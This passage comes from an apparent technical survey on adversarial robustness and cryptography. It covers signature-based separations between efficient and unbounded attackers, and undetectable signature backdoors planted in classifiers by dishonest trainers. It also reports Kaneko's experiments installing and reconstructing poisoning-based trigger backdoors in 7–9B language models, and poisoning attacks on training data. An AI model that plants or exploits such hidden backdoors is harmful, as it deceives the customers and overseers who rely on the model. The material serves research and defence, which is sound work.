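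Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable. An applicant who has bought several altered applications can't learn from them how to alter another one. The definition compares two efficient attackers. Both have the classifier, but only the first may request altered versions of inputs it chooses. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs with different labels, and the first may not reuse an altered input it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker of the first kind, some attacker of the second kind does as well, up to a negligible difference. The definition has to be comparative because h may have had ordinary adversarial examples before the backdoor was inserted.

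The proof turns an attacker who sees altered inputs into one who doesn't.

1. The attacker without altered inputs generates a new key pair (sk′, vk′) and replaces vk with vk′ in its copy of the classifier.
2. It runs the other attacker on this modified copy. It can answer every request for an altered input, because it holds sk′.
3. The altered input that comes out almost never contains a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The pair therefore exploits some weakness of h itself, and it works equally well against the original h̃.

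This proof needs strongly unforgeable signatures because a second signature on the same message would give the onlooker a new altered input, which the definition counts as a success. In the signed problem, a second signature is harmless.

The backdoor also separates efficient from unbounded attackers, without adding anything to the data or needing a rejection symbol. For example, on strings of 2,000 zeros or 2,000 ones, the majority classifier h withstands any 999 changes. After the trainer plants a backdoor in h with Ed25519 signatures, every input has an adversarial example for the resulting classifier h̃ within 513 changes. An unbounded attacker finds it by forging a signature, so the adversarial risk against that attacker is 1 at budgets from 513 to 999. An efficient attacker without the signing key sk almost never finds an input on which h̃ differs from h, so its success rate at those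 budgets stays negligible.

This separation follows directly from the construction and applies only to h̃. The defender would have been better off keeping h, which resists both attackers. In the signed problem, the signature check protects a fragile classifier from efficient attackers, while here it makes a robust classifier fragile against unbounded attackers and the key holder. Goldwasser and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that they use signatures to create adversarial examples while Garg and colleagues use them to mitigate such examples. Goldwasser and colleagues add that their non-replicable backdoor can also be read as a model whose adversarial examples only an inefficient attacker can find, and they call for more work on the connection.

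### Testing a classifier for robustness

If a training procedure always returns perfectly robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in them, then no efficient test can distinguish a classifier with no adversarial examples from one that has an adversarial example next to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness, and they stress that it applies to any future robust training method.

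The obstacle depends on what the tester can see. The signature backdoor works for every training procedure but defeats only tests based on queries. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors designed to evade testers who read the weights, but only for two specific kinds of network with randomly chosen features. In one of these, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. But this version is easy to copy, because it is activated by adding the backdoor key to the input. Anyone who sees one input before and after can subtract the two to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

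A certifier can avoid false certificates by refusing to certify any classifier of this kind, but it can't approve the honest ones while rejecting the backdoored ones. To tell them apart, it would need information from outside the classifier, such as proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm with properly generated random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs suit a customer who is only renting computing power. They are much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

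Further training by the customer may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. They suggest instead adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the classifier's outputs. If each bit of a signed CIFAR-10 picture flips with probability 1 in 1,000, all 24,576 bits survive about twice in 100 billion attempts, so the planted signature almost never verifies. But the customer has to know roughly how large the trainer's alterations are. A trainer who expects the noise can protect the backdoor with an error-correcting code, and noise strong enough to overcome that code may ruin the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

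### Can a network learn to verify signatures?

In both the signed problem and the signature backdoor, a programmer writes the verification routine into the classifier. Neural networks normally learn their behaviour from labelled examples, so a simpler plan would be to have one learn the check by training on signed inputs.

The examples from the signed problem wouldn't teach a network to check signatures. They all carry valid signatures, and on such inputs hₙ and the unprotected h give identical answers, so a network that ignores the signature fits the data just as well. The trainer would have to add tampered inputs with the label ⋆. These are easy to make when the key pairs are fresh, since the trainer can change the picture and leave the signature alone.

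Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, analyses what a model can learn about a backdoor from labels. An attacker has a secret rule V that marks some inputs as triggers, and wants a model to behave normally except on triggers. Poisoning here means that the training inputs come from some distribution D and V influences training only through their labels. Installation succeeds if the trained model behaves abnormally on nearly all triggers from D and on very few other inputs.

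Kaneko's central argument takes only a few lines. Consider the following procedure.

1. Take a set of inputs from D, each labelled with V(x).
2. Run the attacker's training procedure on them.
3. To predict V for a new input, give it to the trained model and see whether the backdoor fires.

This procedure takes labelled examples of V and returns an accurate predictor of V, so it is a learning algorithm for V. Its error is at most the larger of the model's error rates on triggers and on other inputs. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, then no efficient attacker can install it through labels. A defender with as many labelled examples as a successful attacker can reconstruct V by running the same training.

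Hiding a cryptographic key in the rule doesn't change this. If the input contains the key, a defender with full access to the model and its inputs can read it. If the weights contain the key, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Suppose a MAC's tags come from a pseudorandom function, and a network has to distinguish correctly tagged pictures from pictures with random tags. To anyone without the key, the correct tag on a new picture also looks random. An efficient training procedure that did better than chance on new pictures would break the pseudorandom function, so someone has to put the key into the classifier directly.

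Signatures are different because unforgeability makes signing hard but implies little about how hard it is to learn to verify. If the source appends a permanent vk to every signature, a purpose-built learner can read it off and verify perfectly, though it still can't sign. With fresh key pairs, the check is a fixed public function of the input, so it can be built into the learner from the start. Kaneko's theorem doesn't forbid either approach. It also doesn't enable a defender who has reconstructed a signature check to produce new triggers, and Kaneko explicitly separates reconstructing a rule from finding an input that satisfies it. Whether ordinary training would find a signature check on its own is an empirical question.

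The closest evidence comes from Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The inputs were sequences of 16 integers between 0 and 1,023. Both of Kaneko's rules multiply each integer by a secret weight, add the results modulo 1,024, and mark the sequence as a trigger if the total is at least 512. In the sparse rule, one secret position has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so a sequence is a trigger whenever the integer at that position is at least 512. In the dense rule, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them is a small instance of learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers assume is hard at larger sizes.

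The attacker's model learned to respond to triggers with a fixed phrase, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to detect triggers. Both had the same number of examples. The figures below are for 10,000 triggers and give the two classes equal weight, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Rule | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
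| Sparse | 86 to 94% | 85 to 93% | 90 to 94% |
| Dense | 50 to 51% | 48 to 51% | 82 to 87% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to chance on the sparse rule too, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the dense rule, neither side improved at any sample size. The models memorised most of the training examples but did not generalise to new ones. Both rules had a secret known only to the attacker, so secrecy alone didn't make a rule hard to reconstruct.

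A second experiment used triggers that contain every string from a secret set of one to ten strings. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to get its error down to 5 per cent, testing six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. Attacker and defender typically needed either the same sample size or sizes one step apart. The defender also tried working without the attacker's labels, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and observing how the backdoored model responded. This required no extra examples for one or two strings and about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Access to a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee the representative supply of triggers that the theorem assumes. For a signature backdoor, getting triggers would be a serious difficulty, because only the key holder can make them.

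Three published backdoor attacks on language models, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results. The attackers averaged 86, 79 and 90 per cent accuracy, and the defenders averaged 84, 80 and 88 per cent.

None of these experiments trained a network to verify signatures. Kaneko notes that at 16 integers the relevant difficulty is the one that gradient-based learners face, so the failure on the dense rule reflects the training method more than cryptographic hardness. But signature verification also depends on almost every input bit at once, and it requires a far longer computation than a weighted sum, so a network trained in the ordinary way would very probably memorise those examples too. Kaneko's theorem leaves other routes open, including tampering with the training randomness, optimising training inputs against the key, and changing the weights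 directly, as Goldwasser and colleagues do for their signature backdoor.

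## Which perturbations and data distributions allow a separation?

The signed problem separates efficient from unbounded attackers because some parts of its inputs take a larger perturbation to rewrite than others. The perturbation budget must be large enough for the unbounded attacker to replace the signature, but too small for any attacker to overwrite the encoded key. Both limits depend on how perturbation size is measured. The data distribution matters too, because when the coordinates of an input are independent, even efficient attackers can find adversarial examples once the budget is large enough.

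### Cheap and expensive parts under Hamming distance

In the photograph example, the separation runs from 536 bit changes to 1,621, the most that the Gilbert–Varshamov code is guaranteed to correct. A classifier that may reject inputs could instead accept only exact encodings of the key and output ⋆ for everything else, so it wouldn't need to correct errors. An attacker must then turn one encoding into another, which takes at least 3,243 changes. This variant, which Garg and colleagues don't discuss, would extend the separation to 3,242 changes. If the code is linear, it also avoids the problem of fast decoding, because the classifier can recognise an exact encoding by checking linear equations. The drawback is that one flipped bit in the key now causes a rejection, as it already does in the picture and the signature.

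The requirement that the signature take few changes to replace is less strict. An unbounded attacker can sometimes keep the signature and look for an altered picture for which it is still valid. An Ed25519 signature is valid for another, random picture with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵². After changing one pixel, the attacker can flip some of the 3,072 lowest-order bits of the colour values, which barely affect the picture. There are about 2²⁵³ ways to flip 32 of them, so the old signature is probably valid for one of the resulting pictures. The whole attack takes about 56 changes, compared with the earlier estimate of 84. An efficient attacker can't find this picture, because doing so would also be forging a signature.

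### Other measures of distance

Research on image classifiers often limits the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The attacker may alter every coordinate, but each by at most ε. Rewriting a million-bit signature therefore requires no larger ε than rewriting one bit. The ε required depends on the gap between the numbers that represent 0 and 1.

- The signature's levels must be at most ε apart, so that the attacker can turn any signature into any other.
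- The key's levels must be more than 2ε apart, so that every altered value is still closer to its original level than to the other one.

For example, suppose the attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8. The sampler could write signature bits as 0 or 8 and key bits as 0 or 255. The key would need no error-correcting code, and a signed CIFAR-10 picture would have 3,072 + 512 + 256 = 3,840 values. The unbounded attacker can change the values of both the picture and the signature by the full 8 at once. The signature therefore gives no protection against this attacker, who succeeds exactly as often against hₙ as against h.

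Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the signature has ℓ coordinates with levels g apart, rewriting it moves the input by at most g√ℓ. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and a change of Euclidean size 0.5 is enough to fool h. With signature levels 1/255 apart, rewriting 512 bits moves the input by at most 0.09, and the combined attack moves it by √(0.5² + 0.09²), or about 0.51. If the sampler writes each key bit four times, as zeros or ones, and the classifier averages the copies, the key survives any change smaller than 1. The two attackers then differ at budgets from 0.51 to just under 1.

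The table gives the general conditions, where b is the size of the change to x that fools h, G is the gap between the key's levels, and D is the smallest number of coordinates in which two encoded keys differ.

| Measure of change | Cost of altering x and rewriting the signature, at most | Key recoverable at budgets below |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance | b + ℓ | D/2 |
| Largest change to a coordinate | the larger of b and g | G/2 |
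| Euclidean distance | √(b² + g²ℓ) | G√D/2 |

If the classifier rejects every inexact encoding, the limits in the last column double.

The placement of the signature also matters in the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. Their proof uses Euclidean distance on strings of zeros and ones, where rewriting an n-bit signature and one further bit moves the input by at most √(n + 1), or about 22.6 with Ed25519. They remark that the construction generalises easily to other norms. This is immediate for Hamming distance. If distance is instead the largest change to any coordinate, the trainer has to put the signature in low-order digits, because switching a coordinate from 0 to 1 uses its whole range.

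Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler backdoor that uses a checksum instead of a signature. It divides the coordinates into n groups and activates when the parity of the number of non-negative values in each group matches a secret pattern. The trainer can trigger it by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group, plus one more to choose the output. Each change is small if the trainer picks the coordinate closest to zero in each group, which the construction allows. Goldwasser and colleagues say the changes are small assuming that the input space is bounded, but boundedness isn't enough, because flipping the sign of 1 moves that coordinate by 2.

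### Attacks on independent coordinates

A product distribution draws every coordinate independently of the others, as in a sequence of coin tosses. Photographs don't come from one, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Product distributions with many coordinates show concentration of measure under Hamming distance, which means that if a set has some fixed probability, even a small one, nearly every point can be moved into it by changing at most about √N of its N coordinates. Existence theorems like that of Diochnos and colleagues come from applying this to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

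Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, showed that an efficient attacker can find such changes. Their theorem covers every classification task whose inputs come from a product distribution. If a classifier's error is μ, a polynomial-time attacker can raise it to any ρ < 1 by changing on average at most

(2/μ) · √(N ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

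coordinates. The attacker needs to query the classifier and the true labelling function and to draw new inputs, but doesn't need to see inside the classifier.

The theorem is mainly of interest for large N. By this formula, going from 1 to 50 per cent takes up to 235√N changes, 200 times the 1.17√N of the existence theorem. The 235√N bound exceeds N for strings shorter than about 55,000 bits. The proof's bound on the running time grows as N¹². Even so, the theorem shows that computational hardness does not in general protect classifiers on these distributions. It left open the cases of other distributions and of distances such as ℓ∞, which Garg and colleagues took up.

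### From coin tossing to adversarial examples

The proof adapts Kalai, Komargodski and Raz's attack on coin-tossing protocols. In such a protocol, N people take turns announcing a message, and a public rule converts the N messages into one bit. The attacker sees each message before the others do, can replace some of the messages, and wants the bit to be 1. For a classifier, the messages correspond to the coordinates of the input, and the bit is 1 if the classifier errs on the final input.

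The attacker works through the input from left to right. At each point, let p be the probability that the classifier will err if the remaining coordinates are drawn afresh. p starts at μ and is either 0 or 1 after the last coordinate. The attacker chooses a threshold τ and treats each coordinate as follows.

1. If some value would raise p by at least τ, use that value.
2. Otherwise, if the actual value would lower p by τ or more, replace it with the best value available.
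3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

Suppose the classifier errs exactly on strings with an odd number of ones. Then p stays at 1/2 until the last bit, and the attacker can make the number odd by changing at most that bit.

In general, the coordinates that the attacker leaves alone move p in steps smaller than τ, with no downward trend. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on sums of such steps, limits the probability that they lower p by a total of μ to at most about e^(−μ²/(2Nτ²)). This probability is small if τ is somewhat smaller than μ/√N, so p rarely reaches 0. Since p must end at 0 or 1, it almost always ends at 1. Each change gains at least τ compared with leaving the coordinate alone, and the total gain can't exceed 1, so the attacker makes about 1/τ changes on average, which is on the order of √N/μ.

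The attacker can't compute p exactly but can estimate it by completing the string at random many times and counting how often the classifier errs, which makes the attack efficient. The general attack of Kalai and colleagues took exponential time and couldn't choose whether to push the bit towards 0 or 1. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody made that choice possible by letting the attacker see each value before deciding whether to replace it, a natural assumption when the attacker already holds the input.

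### Fewer changes and rarer errors

The attack becomes useless when the classifier's error falls to about 1/√N, because τ must then be so small that the attacker may have to change every coordinate. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) solved this by measuring progress in ratios. Its attacker changes a coordinate if doing so would multiply p by at least e^λ, or if leaving it alone would divide p by at least e^λ. An increase in p from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2.

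To count the changes, they follow the quantity ln(1/p), which starts at ln(1/μ) and ends at 0 when the attack succeeds. Each change lowers it by at least λ compared with leaving the coordinate alone, while random variation raises it by at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. Hence

λ · (expected number of changes) − Nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

The best choice of λ gives an average of at most √(2N ln(1/μ)) changes. For a 10,000-bit input, this is about 303 changes if the initial error is 1 per cent and about 429 if it is one in 10,000. The earlier formula gives a limit of 46,000 changes for raising the error from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, which is more than the number of bits in the string. The new attack can raise the error as close to 1 as desired, and it runs in polynomial time as long as the initial error is at least one over some polynomial. Very small values of p are hard to estimate, so the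 practical version stops if p falls too far, which rarely happens. In general, no attack can reduce the number of changes by more than a constant factor, because the existence theorem is tight.

Etesami and colleagues also prove that two simpler kinds of attack would, in general, need exponentially many queries. In the first, the attacker fixes a list of nearby strings in advance and tests them all. In the second, the attacker can base each query on earlier answers but only queries strings within the permitted distance. Their own attack avoids these lower bounds by querying random completions, most of which are far from the original input. It therefore relies on being able to query h on any input, which the security game allows. The lower bounds apply to attackers who know nothing about the classifier except its answers.

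For Euclidean distance, the proven efficient attack still needs larger changes than an unbounded attacker does. If the coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, adversarial examples exist at a distance that doesn't grow with N, but the efficient attack of Etesami and colleagues needs a distance of about N^(1/4), times a power of log N. Nobody has shown that a better efficient attack is impossible, so this gap doesn't establish a separation.

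*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the existence results to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label, for inputs spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. Its concentration bound implies that if the target class fills a tenth of the cube, 99 per cent of all points lie within a Euclidean distance of about 2.1 from it, in any number of dimensions. The argument doesn't provide an efficient way to find a nearby point in the target class.

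Real images seem to behave differently from product distributions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated concentration from samples of several image benchmarks and found strong evidence that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these benchmarks. The theorems for product distributions therefore neither explain the attacks on image classifiers nor rule out computational robustness for images.

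### Why the attack fails on signed inputs

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use the error-region rule, whereas Garg and colleagues use the corrupted-input rule and let the classifier reject inputs. This difference doesn't explain why signed inputs resist the attack.

On a product distribution, the rules of Garg and colleagues would make the attacker's task easier. Suppose an accurate classifier outputs each of two labels half the time. Given an input with label 0, the attacker can aim for the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, which has probability about 1/2. The attack of Etesami and colleagues then reaches this set with on the order of √N changes, even if the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. Being able to reject inputs doesn't help the classifier, because it gives every input in the target set a definite label.

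Signed inputs resist efficient attackers because their parts depend on each other. If an input's coordinates are independent, an attacker can change one, keep the rest, and still have a plausible input. This doesn't work on a signed input, because the signature σ depends on both x and the signing key.

Both papers on computational concentration also cover dependent coordinates, but in that version the attacker redraws each later coordinate to fit the changes made so far, and needs an efficient way to do so. A signed input can be drawn in two natural orders, and neither gives a successful attack.

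- If the key comes first, then x, then σ, the attacker has to draw a valid signature on the altered x under a given key. This is forgery.
- If x comes first, the attacker can generate a new key pair and sign the altered x with it. This is easy, but it replaces the encoded key, which takes more changes than the budget allows. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because for dependent coordinates it counts only the values that the attacker overrides and not the later ones that change as a result.

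However, not every separation requires dependence. The signature backdoor gives a separation on a product distribution at budgets well below √N. For example, the inputs can be uniformly random strings of 100 million bits, each labelled with its majority bit. A trainer plants a backdoor in the majority classifier using Ed25519 signatures and a random key. An unbounded attacker can forge the trigger and get the wrong label on every input with at most 513 changes. An efficient attacker without the key can only try to change the majority, and 513 changes are enough to do so on about 8 per cent of inputs. This share shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer.

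At a budget of √N, which is 10,000 changes here, an efficient attacker can reverse the majority on about 95 per cent of inputs, which leaves little difference between efficient and unbounded attackers. On product distributions with two balanced labels, concentration therefore rules out a useful separation only above a budget on the order of √N. In the signed problem, the efficient attacker fails even with a budget proportional to the input length.

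### Poisoned training data

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody apply the same theorem to poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training data instead of the test input. Here each of the m training examples counts as one coordinate. The examples are drawn independently, so the training set follows a product distribution even if the pixels within each picture depend on each other.

The attacker picks a bad outcome, such as the trained classifier mislabeling a particular picture. If this outcome has probability μ over the random choice of training set, the attacker can raise the probability to ρ by replacing on average at most (2/μ) · √(m ln(2/(1 − ρ))) examples. The replacements all have correct labels. The attacker can also work while the data are being collected, because each decision depends only on the examples so far. In a second version of the theorem, the attacker raises the probability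 that the classifier's overall error exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and the learner misclassifies the chosen picture for 10 per cent of training sets. The original formula allows about 10,300 replacements to raise that error rate to 99 per cent. The formula of Etesami and colleagues allows about 480, just under 1 per cent of the data.

The attack would take an enormous amount of computing time on a modern network. To estimate the effect of one replacement, the attacker has to fill in the rest of the training set at random and retrain the classifier many times, then repeat this for every example. The attack also needs an outcome that already happens with noticeable probability. Etesami and colleagues explain that it doesn't contradict known methods for learning from poisoned data, because for classification those methods bound the overall error, not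 the probability of an arbitrary bad outcome.

Signing the individual examples doesn't prevent this attack. The dependence between x, σ and the key within each example protects a signed input at test time, but different training examples are still independent. Anyone can sample signed data using fresh key pairs, so the attacker can generate as many correctly labelled and validly signed replacements as needed.

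A permanent signing key held by the data source may not help either. The attack only has to choose among randomly drawn examples, so an attacker who can collect enough genuine signed examples doesn't need to sign anything. The source could prevent substitution by signing each example together with its label and its position in the training set, under a key the learner already knows. An example signed for position 12 would then be invalid at position 500, and an attacker with only one genuine example for each position would have nothing to substitute.

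Without such a measure, the signed classifier hₙ also mislabels any picture that poisoning makes h mislabel, even when the picture arrives unaltered and with a valid signature.

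## Which hardness assumptions are enough, and which are unavoidable?

The signed problem separates efficient from unbounded attackers only if efficient attackers can't break its signature scheme. One-way functions are enough to build such a scheme, and the harder they are to invert, the shorter the signatures can be. Garg and colleagues prove that any separation requires hard problems of some kind, but they don't prove that it requires one-way functions.

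### Signatures from one-way functions

The signed problem uses each key once, so one-time signatures are enough. Leslie Lamport's 1970s scheme builds them directly from a one-way function f. The signer signs a d-bit message x as follows.

1. For each position in the message, draw two random strings of k bits, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. These 2d strings are the signing key.
2. Apply f to each string and publish the results as the verification key.
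3. For each position, reveal the string that belongs to the actual bit of x. The revealed strings are the signature.

The verifier applies f to the revealed strings and compares the results with the published values. To change the seventh bit from 0 to 1, an attacker needs a string that f maps to the published value for "seventh bit is 1". The signer never revealed one, so the attacker has to invert f. Given a forger who succeeds with probability p, one can invert f on a random input with probability at least p/(2d) by placing the value to be inverted at a random position in the verification key.

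Lamport's keys are longer than the message. In 1989 Moni Naor and Moti Yung built signatures for many messages from one-way functions that never map two different inputs to the same value. Rompel extended this to every one-way function a year later.

The converse, that secure signatures imply one-way functions, is much easier to prove. Key generation turns random bits into a verification key and a signing key. Anyone who could efficiently find random bits that produce a given verification key could rerun key generation on them, get a working signing key, and forge signatures. The map from random bits to verification key must therefore be one-way, so secure signatures exist exactly when one-way functions do.

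### How short can a signature be?

If the signature length ℓ is only 3 log₂ n bits, an efficient attacker can try all n³ possible signatures. So ℓ must grow faster than any constant multiple of log n. But a longer signature also makes the unbounded attacker's task harder, since it may have to change all ℓ bits.

A similar limit applies to every separation, with or without signatures. The attacker's budget of b bit changes must grow at least slowly with the input length n. An n-bit string has at most (n + 1)^b neighbours within b changes, so if b is constant, an efficient attacker can query the classifier on all of them and do as well as an unbounded one.

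Garg and colleagues rely on exponentially hard one-way functions for their polylogarithmic signatures. Inverting such a function on k-bit inputs takes time 2^(ck) for some constant c > 0. If k is (log₂ n)², then 2^(ck) equals n^(c log₂ n), which eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. The signature length is polynomial in k, so it is polylogarithmic in n.

Ordinary one-way functions give a separation, by a short argument that Garg and colleagues don't include. Suppose that at security level k the signature and the key each have at most k^a bits, for some constant a. Pick any δ between 0 and 1 and set k = n^(δ/a).

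- Signatures now have at most n^δ bits.
- An attacker whose running time is polynomial in n also has a running time polynomial in k, because n is a fixed power of k. The chance of a forgery is therefore negligible in k, and for the same reason negligible in n.
- The sampler pads the shorter key with zeros and encodes it in n bits as before.

The unbounded attacker needs at most b + n^δ changes, while the efficient attacker fails even with er·n changes. With δ = 0.1, the first number is already a vanishing fraction of the second. The stronger assumption only widens this gap, by reducing the n^δ term to a power of log n.

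Polylogarithmic signatures also do not require full exponential hardness. If inversion takes time 2^(k^γ) for some constant γ > 0, then k = (log₂ n)^(2/γ) is large enough. This has become relevant because the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables using AND, OR and NOT. It states that, for formulas in a standard form called 3SAT, deciding whether some choice of values makes the formula true takes time 2^(εn) for some constant ε > 0, where n is now the number of variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes how algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The exponent in their running time is on the order of n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

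That paper doesn't include the consequences for one-way functions, but they are easy to work out. Inverting f amounts to satisfying a formula with roughly one variable for each gate in a circuit that computes f. If f takes k bits and the number of gates is proportional to k, the new algorithms invert f in less than exponential time, so f isn't exponentially hard. If the circuit has k² gates, the algorithms are slower than trying all 2^k inputs, and f may still be exponentially hard. Brunner and colleagues also consider it plausible that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. One-way functions of that strength would be more than enough for polylogarithmic signatures.

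OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing in practice, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an ordinary exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Quantum computers and longer signatures

A large quantum computer would be as effective as an unbounded attacker against Ed25519, because it could compute the signing key from the verification key in polynomial time.

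Several schemes are also designed to resist quantum computers. *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a status page from the US standards institute NIST, last updated in June 2026, lists two signature standards finished in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, so it is closer to the minimal assumption. A third standard, based on the Falcon scheme, is still in development. In *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, Moody, Alagic and colleagues (2026) name nine more candidates that have reached a third round of evaluation.

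These schemes have much longer signatures than Ed25519. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, has a verification key of 1,312 bytes (10,496 bits) and a signature of 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits), according to NIST slides by Regenscheid (2026). With ML-DSA-44, the unbounded attacker needs up to 24 + 19,360 = 19,384 changes against the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 pictures. If the encoded key has 131,072 bits, the Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees a code that survives about 21,950 changes, so a separation still exists, but over a narrow range.

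| Signature scheme | Key, in bits | Signature, in bits | Encoded key, in bits | Budgets with a separation | Designed to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 256 | 512 | 8,192 | 536 to 1,621 | no |
| ML-DSA-44 | 10,496 | 19,360 | 131,072 | 19,384 to about 21,950 | yes |
| Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44 together | 10,752 | 19,872 | 131,072 | 19,896 to about 21,820 | yes |
| SLH-DSA, shortest signature in the 2024 standard | 256 | 62,848 | 524,288 | 62,872 to about 127,660 | yes |

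With ML-DSA-44, the whole input has 175,008 bits, about seven times as many as the picture. The unbounded attacker may have to change 11 per cent of the input, compared with 1.6 per cent for Ed25519. The codes in the table again lack a fast decoder. A binary Goppa code has one but needs about 379,000 bits to correct 19,384 changes to an ML-DSA-44 key. A classifier that rejects every inexact encoding could keep the 131,072 bits and would extend the range to about 43,900 changes.

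SLH-DSA signatures are long partly because each key must stay secure for a very large number of messages. In April 2026, NIST published a draft with additional versions for keys that sign fewer messages. The signed problem needs only one signature per key.

### Recent attacks on signature schemes

AI models have found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026. The most direct attack on a signature scheme is against HAWK, one of the nine candidates. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered keys for HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a challenge for codebreakers, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. In a signed problem built on HAWK-256, anyone with such a server could do what only an unbounded attacker is supposed to be able to do. The attack doesn't extend to the other candidates,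 and HAWK remains under evaluation.

A second result concerns the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found a new quantum attack on it. The panel of cryptographers that examined the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations on ML-DSA-44, many more than older attacks that are already infeasible. The panel also says that Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers, so the ML-DSA-44 row of the table does not change.

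The attack does matter for the theory. Lattices of this type consist of structured components of size k. If designers enlarge the components but keep their number fixed, the attack takes time k^(O(log k)), which is more than any polynomial in k but far less than an exponential. When k = n^δ, this time still exceeds every polynomial in n, so a separation against quantum attackers is still possible. It no longer does if k is only a power of log n, so lattices scaled up in this way can't provide polylogarithmic signatures against a quantum computer. ML-DSA instead keeps the component size at 256 and adds more components. CIRG points out that the asymptotic speedup doesn't apply in that case.

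OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. If elliptic-curve signatures are among the weak schemes, the Ed25519 example might fail even against attackers using ordinary computers.

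### Every separation needs hard problems

A broken signature scheme can be replaced, so the failure of one scheme doesn't rule out separations in general. But they would all disappear if P equalled NP, because any solution that is easy to check would then also be easy to find. An adversarial example is easy to check by counting the changed bits and running the classifier, so an efficient attacker could find one whenever one exists within the budget.

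This only shows that a separation requires some hard instances to exist, perhaps very rare ones. Theorem 18 in the preprint by Garg and colleagues proves more, under the following assumptions about a learner L and a task with distribution D.

1. L is computationally robust with risk at most α at budget b.
2. Against unbounded attackers, its adversarial risk at the same budget is at least β.
3. The gap β − α is at least ε, where ε is one over some polynomial in n.
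4. An efficient algorithm can sample from D.
5. An efficient algorithm can check whether two inputs are within distance b of each other.

It follows that a hard sampler for NP exists. This is an efficient algorithm that produces Boolean formulas such that each is satisfiable except with negligible probability, but any efficient solver finds a satisfying assignment with only negligible probability. The proof also requires L and its classifiers to be efficient.

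The fourth condition excludes the version of the signed problem that uses one permanent key, because only the key holder can sample from it. The fifth holds trivially for Hamming distance but could fail if "close" meant that two pictures look alike to a person.

### From adversarial examples to formulas

The proof starts by turning each attack into a formula.

1. Draw a training set, run L on it to obtain a classifier h, and draw a test example (x, y).
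2. Write the statement "x′ wins the game against h on (x, y)" as a Boolean formula. The Cook–Levin theorem, which made satisfiability the standard hard problem of NP, converts any efficient check into a formula of polynomial size.

Any satisfying assignment contains a successful x′, so an efficient solver would also be an efficient attacker. The formula is satisfiable with probability at least β, but an efficient solver succeeds with probability at most about α. For signed CIFAR-10 pictures, at least 68 per cent of the formulas have a solution, and an efficient solver finds one for about 10 per cent.

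The formula printed in the preprint checks only that x′ is within the budget and that h(x′) differs from y. It must also check that h doesn't output ⋆ on a changed input. Otherwise anyone could satisfy the formulas for the signed problem by flipping a single bit, since ⋆ differs from y.

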